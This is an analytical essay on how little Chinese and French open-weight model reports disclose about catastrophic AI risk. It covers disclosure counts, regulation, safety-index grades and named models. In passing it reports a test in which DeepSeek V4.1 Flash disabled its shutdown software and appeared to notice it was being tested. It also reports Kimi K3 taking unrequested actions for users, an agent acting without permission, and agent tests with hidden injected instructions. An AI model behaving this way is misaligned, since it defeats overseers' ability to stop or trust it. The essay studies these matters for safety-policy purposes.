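# Why Chinese open model reports say so little about catastrophic AI risk

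## What exactly needs explaining?

Chinese companies make many of the world's most widely used open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a major model usually publishes a technical report on the model's design, training and test results. Few of these reports discuss whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or might resist the people running it. Those that discuss safety mostly focus on keeping harmful or forbidden content out of the model's answers.

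DeepSeek is the best known of the developers. It is a Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model set off a record one-day fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's market value in January 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes GLM. MiniMax and StepFun are also start-ups, and Tencent is the internet conglomerate behind WeChat. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 15.8% for American developers.

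The models have become much more capable since then. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning long tasks carried out with software tools. Moonshot followed in July with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes it as by far the largest open-weight model.

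Testing before release matters more for open models. A company that offers a model only through its own website can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and a user with moderate skill can retrain an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

A technical report mainly tells other engineers and prospective users how the model works and how well it scores. A system card focuses on one model's risks and describes what the developer tested for, what it found and which safeguards it added. Some developers also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A developer that issues no system card can still put safety results in its technical report or in a separate paper, so a missing card is weak evidence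 that it published none. It is more useful to count safety disclosures, meaning published safety test results that a reader can match to a named model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays a count that found such disclosures for roughly 4% of releases by nine leading Chinese developers.

### Two kinds of test

TC260, the national committee that writes China's AI safety standards, lists 31 risks in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). One is discriminatory content, such as insults about an ethnic group. The developer has to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, draw at least 300 of them at random, and show that the model refuses at least 95% of those. A model can't pass by refusing everything, because it may refuse no more than 5% of the questions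 in a separate bank that it should answer. The tester needs only the model's answers to decide whether it passed.

This tests content security, the Chinese regulatory aim of keeping illegal, politically forbidden or socially harmful material out of a system's output. In a content-compliance framing, a model counts as safe if its output obeys such rules.

Tests for pathogen risk work differently. They measure whether a person with some training in biology would get further towards producing a dangerous virus with the model than with textbooks and a search engine. One method is to give the model expert-level laboratory problems. Another is to give two groups of people the same harmless stand-in task and let only one group use the model. The model's answers may read like ordinary laboratory advice, with nothing offensive or politically sensitive in them. If the weights are open, what the model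 can help a person do matters even when it refuses, because a user can train the refusals away.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause catastrophic harm or act outside human control. The harm may come from catastrophic misuse, in which people use a model to cause mass harm, for example with biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. It may also come from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. At the extreme, misalignment could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

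AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes a Chinese test for loss of control. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. When the testers warned the model that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use may differ. A content filter would have flagged none of these runs, because disabling a program is an action and breaks no rule about what a model may say.

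### One word for safety and security

Much of the confusion in comparisons between China and other countries comes from the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". For example, the TC260 document's own English title uses "security", but its American translators chose "safety" on the grounds that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse.

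Zhao (2026) argues in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* that using *anquan* for both safety and security causes practical problems in engineering. In classical usage, safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that outside threats do to the system. Zhao gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers say they have dealt with every known hazard. An attacker could still install a false software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the review papers call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may check the list of hazards and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao proposes a separate word, *anbao*, for security.

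The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, but using separate words would still not specify which risks are meant. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, that *anquan* in Chinese AI debates has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control or weapons. Contacts close to the regulators told them that its working meaning was security and information control. Official use is broader still. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports on a state-led "safety benchmark" that is meant to address data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

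The ambiguity has led two analysts to read the same document in opposite ways. In December 2024, Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, disagreed. Ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed to a set of content standards that put political security first, and Colville took those standards as the better guide to what the signatories meant. The pledge's wording doesn't show which reading is right, because *anquan* allows both. It is safer to classify a published result by what the testers measured. A model may score 97% on a "safety" test that doesn't cover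 pathogens, and a test of hacking ability may appear under a heading that an English translator renders as "security".

### Five explanations

Why developers publish so little on catastrophic risk is a matter of dispute, and there are five main candidates.

- Content-centred regulation: Chinese regulators check whether output obeys content rules, and developers test what the regulators check. Graylin and colleagues found that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own.
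- Caution under US export controls: a developer that publishes evidence of a dangerous capability may fear a place on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.
- Commercial incentives: good safety results may win few customers, and bad ones may drive some away.
- Different beliefs about risk: the people who run the companies may think catastrophe unlikely or remote. Several experts long held that China was not "AGI-pilled", as Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls (roughly, not persuaded that AI with human-level abilities is close), although Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces concern about AI safety among a small group of Chinese scientists back to the late 2010s.
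- Too few safety staff: dangerous-capability evaluations take specialists and computing power, and a developer short of both will probably spend them on making the model better.

### Testing and publishing

A result reaches the public only if the developer ran the test and then chose to release what it found. The share of models with a published result is therefore a product of two rates:

P(published) = P(tested) × P(published given tested)

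A publication rate of 4% is, by itself, consistent with any testing rate from 4% to 100%. Developers might have tested 40% of their models and published a tenth of the results (0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04), or tested 5% and published four fifths (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04). The remedy depends on which is true. A rule requiring developers to publish every result they already had would raise the publication rate from 4% to 40% in the first case but only to 5% in the second, where the main need would be more testing.

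The two rates also vary by risk. Testing for content risks must be fairly common, because developers that register a chatbot for public use in China have to submit an assessment report to the authorities. TC260's document does not require them to publish the results. For pathogens or resistance to shutdown, there is no comparable reason to assume that developers ran tests, so a single testing rate for "safety" would combine two very different numbers.

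Each of the five explanations acts mainly on one of the two stages, though none stays entirely within it.

| Explanation | Main effect | Possible effect on the other stage |
|---|---|---|
| Content-centred regulation | Testing: developers run the tests that registration demands | Publishing: a report to the regulator may seem disclosure enough |
| Different beliefs about risk | Testing: few people look for a danger they think remote | Publishing: a team may leave out a result it considers unimportant |
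| Too few safety staff | Testing: nobody is free to design and run the evaluations | Publishing: writing up results takes time as well |
| Caution under US export controls | Publishing: an alarming result could attract attention in Washington | Testing: a developer may prefer to have no such result on file |
| Commercial incentives | Publishing: a poor result could cost sales | Testing: evaluations cost money and can delay a release |

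Because the rates multiply, several moderate causes can together produce a very low figure. Suppose that rules, beliefs and thin staffing limit testing to 20% of models, and that worries about sanctions and sales limit publication to 20% of the results. Disclosure is again 4%. If those worries vanished and developers published everything, disclosure would still reach only 20%. All five explanations can be partly true at once, and good evidence for one does not count against the rest.

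By the same arithmetic, a missing result for a particular model is poor evidence that no test took place, unless there is some independent estimate of how often developers test. If developers tested 40 of 100 models and published results for 4, they tested 36 of the 96 models without published results, or 37.5%. Learning that a model has no published result would then lower the chance that its developer tested it only from 40% to 37.5%. If developers had tested 5 of the 100 models and published results for 4, they would have tested just one of the other 96, or about 1%.

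## How much do Chinese model reports say about safety, and about which risks?

The figure of roughly 4% comes from SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm that covers chips and AI. For *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, published in October 2026, its researchers examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies are five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) and four large technology firms (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu). According to China Economic Review, a release counted only if the researchers could match a published safety-evaluation result to that specific model.

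| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A safety claim without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| A mention only in press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Nine of the 31 results were available at or before launch, which is 1.1% of all releases. The other 22 came out later, when it may no longer be possible to recall an open-weight model.

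For the great majority of releases, the developer published nothing about safety. Of the 44 releases with any safety disclosure, 31 included a figure, so few releases offered only vague reassurance.

The matching rule leaves out company-wide safety policies and research papers that test unnamed internal models. As reported, it also doesn't distinguish between risks, so a refusal rate for insults counts as much as a test of whether a model helps with pathogens. Results on catastrophic risk therefore cover at most 31 releases, and probably fewer. Companies may also have run tests they kept private.

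### How far to trust the count

SemiAnalysis is a commercial firm with a position in the American debate about China, and the title of its October report is a claim about what Beijing will do. In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote for the firm in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China and that an "Intelligence War" had begun. The firm has also studied what Chinese experts write about AI risk.

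SemiAnalysis may have missed some disclosures, because researchers who expect to find little may search less hard, and a result in a Chinese-language appendix or a conference paper is easy to overlook. But even if it missed as many disclosures as the 31 it found, the rate would be only 7.2%. For the rate to reach 20%, it would have to have missed about 140.

The choice of unit matters more, because developers often release a model in several sizes described in one technical report, and a count of releases treats each size as a separate model. Suppose the 857 releases came in families of five, or about 171 families. If the 31 results all belonged to different families, 18% of families would have at least one tested member. If developers had instead tested whole families, the 31 results would come from about six families, and the rate would stay at 3.6%. The first case would be much less worrying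 than the headline figure, especially if the tested member was usually the largest and most capable.

The average also represents the models that matter now less well because it covers such a long period. The period begins in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few developers anywhere published safety tests and many of the models were too weak to help anyone do serious harm. A count of only the 2026 flagship models could look better or worse. The totals also don't separate open-weight models from those available only through a company's own service.

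The count is good evidence that publication is rare across these nine companies' catalogues, but weaker evidence about any one developer or about the few releases that could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe.

### Start-ups and large firms

SemiAnalysis found results for 20 of the start-ups' 317 releases (6.3%) and for 11 of the large firms' 540 (2.0%). That is surprising if one expects safety reporting to grow with a company's resources. A standard test for a difference between two proportions divides the gap by the variation that chance alone would produce:

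z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of releases, and p is the overall rate of 3.6%. The gap is 4.3 percentage points and the denominator is about 1.3 points, so z is about 3.2. If the releases were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 800 times.

The releases are not independent, because a team often makes the same choice about whether to run a safety test for every size of a model. If releases came in families of three that always shared the same outcome, the effective sample would be a third as large and z would fall to about 1.9, just under the conventional threshold of 1.96.

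The comparison also covers only nine companies, so one of them could account for most of the difference. If one start-up had published 14 of the 20 results and made a fifth of the start-ups' releases, the other four start-ups would have a combined rate of 2.4%, close to that of the large firms. Even if every start-up had a higher rate than every large firm, the evidence would be modest. There are 126 ways to choose five companies out of nine, so chance alone would put the five start-ups on top once in 126 times.

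Much of the gap may come from how many models each company releases. The four large firms average 135 releases each and the five start-ups about 63. The start-ups published 4.0 results per company and the large firms 2.8, which reduces the start-ups' lead from a factor of three to about one and a half. A large firm that tests its main model and then releases a dozen small variants will score badly on SemiAnalysis's measure, even if it ran the same tests on its main model as a start-up did.

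Given these figures, it is hard to argue that the large firms, which have far more money and staff, publish more about safety than start-ups do. The figures are not enough to establish that start-ups are more open about it.

### What the documents contain

Sorting the contents of individual documents under five headings helps show which risks the developers discuss, which a count of disclosures doesn't. The headings are content harms, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), chemical and biological misuse, cyber misuse, and loss of control. Under each heading, a test result with a figure is more informative than an unsupported statement that the developer took care.

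A refusal rate for questions about nerve agents belongs under chemical misuse, though for an open model it is less informative than a test of what the model can do. A high score on a hacking benchmark belongs under cyber misuse only if the developer treats it as a possible danger, and otherwise counts as an ordinary measure of capability.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the technical report for two open-weight models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The report runs to more than 50 pages and has no section on safety. Its chapters on training data, post-training, evaluation and future work contain no safety tests and no discussion of misuse. DeepSeek describes filtering its web data to remove machine-generated and templated text, which can degrade a model. It trained specialist models in areas including mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, then merged them into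 one. In the conclusion, the developers say they tried to minimise the risk of a bold new architecture by keeping components they had already validated.

DeepSeek's report is detailed in other areas. A table compares the larger model with five competitors on 22 benchmark results. DeepSeek also had human annotators judge answers to 30 professional tasks from 13 industries, without knowing which model had written each answer. One example of the model's work is a joint marketing proposal for a bubble tea brand and the Beijing Subway. The company also surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers on whether they would make the model their main coding tool (52% said yes, and fewer than 9% said no). It was plainly willing to spend staff time on evaluation and to publish imperfect results, including a loss to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the hardest writing prompts.

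Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) similarly focuses on capabilities. Its results table has 35 rows on coding, agent work, reasoning and vision, and none on safety. The only refusals the post mentions are by a competitor's model. In a footnote on method, Moonshot explains that when Claude Fable 5 declined a request under its usage policy, an older Claude model answered instead, which could affect the comparison.

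The post contains one passage that bears on control. Under "excessive proactiveness", Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous instruction. The company attributes this to training that emphasised long and difficult tasks, and advises users who need firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions. Going beyond what the user intended is a mild case of the behaviour that loss-of-control tests are meant to detect. Moonshot presents it as a product limitation, next to a note about compatibility with other software, and does not report how often it happens.

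| Risk | What would count as a result | DeepSeek-V4 report (data, training and evaluation) | Kimi K3 launch post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content harms | How often the model refuses to produce harmful or forbidden material | None | None |
| Jailbreak resistance | How often refusals hold against prompts written to defeat them | None | None |
| Chemical and biological misuse | How far the model helps a user towards a weapon, or how often it refuses | None | None |
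| Cyber misuse | How well the model finds or exploits software flaws, treated as a danger | None | None |
| Loss of control | How often the model deceives, resists shutdown or exceeds its instructions | None | A warning without a figure |

A launch post is shorter and more promotional than a technical report. Moonshot promised fuller details on training and evaluation with the weights, which were due by 27 July 2026, and The Decoder (2026) reports that it released both the weights and a technical report. Any safety result in that report would have become public only after K3 went on sale on 16 July. Two developers also can't represent all nine, and Alibaba or MiniMax may write differently. But DeepSeek and Moonshot make two of the most capable open models in the world, and both of these documents fit the pattern in the SemiAnalysis count.

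Capability results can still offer clues about a model's dangers. Both documents report scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with 90.1% for DeepSeek's larger model and 93.5% for K3. A model that did badly on such questions would be little use to someone trying to make a pathogen, but a good score doesn't show that a model would be useful, because answering a multiple-choice question is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work. Moonshot also says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Some frontier safety frameworks treat a model's ability to speed up AI research as a risk to test for, but Moonshot's post presents the kernel work as an achievement.

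Most exceptions to the general silence are recent. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment in 2026. Z.ai advertised the hacking scores of its GLM-5.3. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test. Z.ai also withheld the model's weights on safety grounds. A researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had done so.

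### Tests by other people

Outsiders have published safety tests of the same models, which shows that the tests are feasible. The largest comes from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, which makes K2-Horizon, a family of open models unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. For the safety section of *K2-Horizon* (2026), the institute ran its own six models and, for comparison, Kimi K3 and the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model through the same 88 English-language safety tasks. Another language model graded the 16,458 answers that each model produced.

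The researchers then tested K2-Horizon, K3, the smaller DeepSeek model and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as agents, giving them control of browsers, files and coding tools in 311 closed-off tasks. Some tasks contained openly malicious requests. Others hid the harmful instruction in material the model read while working, or had a user push a little further with each message. Some tasks were harmless.

None of this required help from Moonshot or DeepSeek, because anyone with enough hardware can run an open model. The procedure also needs few people, since a language model did the grading. Both developers could have run a comparable test before release. The cost of testing K3 is not trivial, since Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, but it is small compared with the cost of training the model.

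The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested K3 for cyber misuse. They prepared their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) when the model was already on sale but its weights had not yet been released. The Decoder reports that the British institute found K3's abilities far behind those of the leading models. A developer worried about its reputation might have been glad to publish such a fairly reassuring result, but the launch post contains nothing of the kind. Moonshot may simply not have run the test, so the omission doesn't imply that it found anything alarming.

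A company that distributes someone else's model depends on the information the developer has released. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers K3 through its own site with a model card, which lists the collection, labelling and properties of the testing data as "Undisclosed". These fields describe data sets and don't directly concern safety, but they illustrate how little information a distributor may be able to give its customers.

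### Silence about ordinary risks too

The evidence suggests that most Chinese technical reports contain little about safety of any kind. They are usually described as covering harmful content and neglecting catastrophic risk, but that could apply to at most the 44 releases, about 5% of the total, for which SemiAnalysis found any safety disclosure. The DeepSeek and Moonshot documents contain no results on harmful content either.

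Each explanation therefore has to account for the fact that companies publish hardly any content results. Content-centred regulation should leave them with plenty of these results, and favourable ones, given TC260's 95% refusal threshold.

A rough calculation suggests that developers publish few of their content test results. Suppose they tested half of the 857 releases, and all 31 published results came from those tests. They would then have published results for 7% of the models they tested. If they tested only a quarter of the releases, the figure would be 14%. The true share tested is uncertain, because many releases are small variants or unfinished base models that no company offers to the public as a chatbot. But unless that share is very small, most content test results stay private. Regulation may explain which tests developers run, but not why they don't publish the results.

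Fear of export controls also explains only part of the omission. A developer might hide evidence that its model can design a weapon, but it has no obvious reason to hide how often the model refuses to insult an ethnic group. It might leave out safety altogether because a safety section without weapons tests would invite awkward questions, but that makes the explanation more complicated. Doubts about catastrophic risk don't fully explain the omission either, because a person can think runaway AI is far-fetched and still worry about fraud or abuse.

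Commercial incentives and a shortage of safety staff explain the general silence more easily, since both would reduce reporting on every risk. But a staff shortage doesn't easily explain why large firms, which have more people, don't publish at a higher rate. DeepSeek also had people to evaluate its model, using human graders and a staff survey, but it assigned them to writing, search, office work and code. A shortage of safety staff there would therefore partly reflect a choice about priorities.

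Chinese developers may also see a technical report as a document about engineering and performance, where safety is not usually discussed. If so, a missing safety section would reveal little about a company's fears or beliefs, and we would expect developers of open models in other countries to leave safety out too.

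## Do open model developers outside China say more?

If open model developers in other countries also leave catastrophic risk out of their reports, factors specific to China can't fully explain the omission. The closest match is Mistral, a Paris company. Like DeepSeek and Moonshot, it publishes the weights of its largest models and competes with much richer American companies. But its main regulators are European, and it has little reason to fear being put on the US Entity List.

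Google, OpenAI and Meta also release open models, but they are less comparable to the Chinese developers because they built safety teams and testing procedures for their closed models and can use both when they publish weights.

### Mistral's documents

The model card for Large 3, Mistral's flagship at the end of 2025, lists the model's size (675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time), the 3,000 Nvidia chips used to train it, its permissive licence and its intended uses, such as office assistants and scientific work. In the card for the smaller Small 4, from March 2026, Mistral advertises up to three times as many requests per second as the previous version.

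The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no mention of dangerous-capability evaluations of Mistral's Large 3 in any of the five areas it checked: biology and chemistry, hacking, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. It also found no published safety framework, no outside safety testing before release, and no reward scheme for people who report unsafe behaviour. Its list of technical safety research relevant to extreme risks, which runs from 2023 to May 2026, has four entries for Alibaba and none for Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

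Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to identify, assess and manage the risks of its most advanced models, but it hasn't published a framework for doing so. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai signed the Chinese pledge of December 2024 and haven't published frameworks either, so signing a voluntary pledge seems to be poor evidence that a developer will publish a framework.

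The institute's reviewers called Mistral the most dismissive of frontier AI risk among the nine companies they graded. Speaking about military customers rather than catastrophic risk, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", although he accepts responsibility for choosing whom Mistral works with. But a company that publishes weights can't choose who downloads them, so that responsibility hardly applies to an open model.

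Mistral had some warning that its models could give dangerous answers. Davies (2025) reported for Euronews that an American AI security firm had tested two of the company's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. According to the firm, the models gave answers about making the nerve agent VX persist longer in the environment. This was a reason to test the next flagship model for chemical misuse and report the result, though it doesn't establish that the two models would help anyone make a weapon.

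### Large 4 and cyber misuse

Mistral said more about its next flagship, at least on cyber misuse. It made the trillion-parameter Large 4 available to the public on its own servers on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. In between, Mistral had security companies, vetted partners and state authorities attack a version with reduced moderation and expanded hacking abilities to find weaknesses. This order is sensible for an open model because the developer can still change its plans before it releases the weights.

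When Mistral released the weights, it also reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, averaged over the cyber prompts in three public test sets. It included a chart comparing this result with those of other open models.

| Model | Developer's country | Harmful cyber requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 87% |
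| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 51% |

Mistral chose the tests and had an interest in its own model coming first. Even so, the spread among the three Chinese models is far wider than the gap between the best of them and Mistral's model, and Google's Gemma falls in the middle. Moonshot could have advertised K3's figure of about 94%, but its launch post left out safety results.

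The 96.6% figure counts as a safety disclosure and came out on the same day as the weights. SemiAnalysis found a safety result published at or before launch for only 1.1% of the Chinese releases it examined, so Mistral's latest flagship did better on this measure than nearly all of them.

Mistral reported a refusal rate, the same type of measure used in China's content tests, although no Chinese rule required it to. Refusal tests cost little to run, their results are easy to explain and they usually make a model look good, which may be why developers in both China and France favour them. They reveal little about the worst case for open-weight models.

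Mistral presents Large 4's strong cybersecurity results as selling points. The preview solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. On another test, in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it, Large 4 scored 82%, while several closed models scored near zero because they refused. Mistral counts those refusals against its competitors. There is a reasonable case for this, since these abilities help defenders, though they also help attackers. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes how Hugging Face staff tried to respond to a break-in with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open model from Z.ai.

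### How the Future of Life Institute graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey, up to 3 June. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to give each company an overall score out of 4.3.

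Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Three companies failed: xAI of the United States with 0.65, DeepSeek with 0.47 and Mistral with 0.33.

The reviewers gave Mistral, the French company that ranked last, the same grades on disclosure as China's DeepSeek. Both got an F for risk assessment, an F for safety frameworks and a D- for information sharing. Their grades differ only on current harms, a domain that includes safety benchmarks, privacy and military use, where DeepSeek got a D- and Mistral an F.

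A company can also get an F despite publishing safety information. xAI has published a safety framework and some test results, and it failed largely because of what its products did and how weak its safeguards were. For companies that publish almost nothing, a low grade can reflect poor transparency, poor practice or both, and the institute acknowledges that these are hard to distinguish from public evidence. Its survey could have helped, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer it. The institute also chose indicators that reflect the risks it was founded to reduce, so a company that thinks those risks are overblown was likely to score badly.

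The evidence behind the grades is more useful here than the grades, because it shows what each company reported for a named model.

| Model | Chemical and biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | None | None | None |
| DeepSeek V4 | None | None | None |
| Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None | None |
| Z.ai GLM-5 | None | A hacking score, presented as a capability | None |
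| xAI Grok 4.1 | Scores without a risk level | Scores without a risk level | Scores for deception, without a risk level |
| Meta Muse Spark | High risk before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Moderate risk | Moderate risk or lower |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the company's warning level | Above the warning level, below the critical one | Below the warning level |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | "High", below "Critical" | "High", below "Critical" | Slightly more misaligned than earlier models, nothing severe |

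All the companies in the table with dangerous-capability results are American. The four without any are the three Chinese companies and Mistral, which is French. The table doesn't show that the reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing misalignment more openly than its peers and for its handling of an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

Outside testing follows the same split, except at xAI. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all let outsiders test their models before release. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such tests of GLM-5, and there is no public sign that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral did so for the models in the table. Mistral's testing arrangements for Large 4 came later. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against reading too much into outside tests, because a developer that grants access to private information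 can substantially influence when the test takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the result. Most other assessments rely on what the developer has already made public, so they are most limited when it has disclosed little.

### American open releases

The American models in the table are closed, so the difference could be due to whether a model is open rather than which country it comes from. A closed model's developer keeps control of it after release and may have less to lose by admitting it is dangerous.

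OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model in August 2025. For the model card, it retrained the larger version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, assuming that an attacker with the weights would do the same. It concluded that even this version stayed below the "High" level in its safety framework. This is the right test for an open model because it measures what the model can do once its refusals are removed. Google ran a more modest check for its 2025 technical report on Gemma 3. It asked the models questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and rated their knowledge as low.

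So open weights don't prevent a developer from publishing results on catastrophic misuse. But both companies had reassuring results to publish, and both had already written safety frameworks for closed models. A small developer whose only product is an open model would have to build the tests from scratch, and an alarming result would threaten its main release.

A company's closed models are a poor guide to its open ones. Meta judged its closed model Muse Spark to be high risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards, and acceptable only with them. Users can remove such safeguards from open weights, so the assessment doesn't automatically apply to Muse Spark Open, a separate model that appears in Mistral's comparisons. The open version looks much weaker, scoring 6% on a test of coding agents on which Large 4 scored 41%. It may be safer for that reason, but it would need its own assessment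 to show this. NVIDIA, which releases the open Nemotron models, is not among the nine companies in the index.

xAI is an interesting case because it is American and the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. It still published results on biology and hacking for Grok 4.1. The tests were thin, but they show that a company can report something without a large safety staff. Its American competitors had been publishing such results for years, and a model without any would have stood out. In France or China it would not.

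California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law can't explain the older results, because gpt-oss and Grok 4.1 both came out before it took effect in January 2026.

### What the EU Code requires

Mistral works under rules that deal directly with catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The *Code of Practice*, a voluntary guide from July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*,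 Mistral has signed, Meta declined, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act, but those that follow the Code gain a "presumption of conformity". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that this means regulators assume they comply.

The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, as the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) itself specifies. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Blackwell processors. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is plausible for these chips, the total per day would be:

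3,800 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.3 × 10²³

At that rate, training would pass the threshold in about 30 days. A model of this size very probably took longer, so the safety chapter almost certainly covers it. Whether the chapter covers Large 3 is less certain, because that model was trained on fewer and slower chips.

Developers of covered models have to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Their tests must be state of the art and bring out abilities a model might not show by default. They also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

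Companies record the results in two documents. A framework sets out how the company assesses risk and how much risk it will accept, and a model report covers a specific model, much as a system card does. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains that companies give both to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, by the time they release the model. Publicly, the Code calls only for summaries, and only so far as these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It also lets companies remove sensitive material.

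Mistral could therefore have tested a model for all four risks, filed a full report in Brussels and published nothing. It has no public framework, and outsiders can't tell whether it has a private one. Chinese developers' content assessments can also remain unpublished.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, getting access to models or ordering a recall. Large 3 came out between the two dates, without public dangerous-capability results. Large 4 came out after the second date, with a refusal rate and an account of outside testing.

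The timing fits both the possibility that enforcement made Mistral more open and a simpler commercial explanation. Mistral was selling Large 4 to security teams, who want a model that helps with legitimate work and refuses criminals, and it advertised a number that addresses that concern. If pressure from the Code were the reason, Mistral should also publish results on biological weapons and loss of control, which few of those customers ask about. Those results would be much better evidence that European law had changed what Mistral tells the public.

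### What one European company can prove

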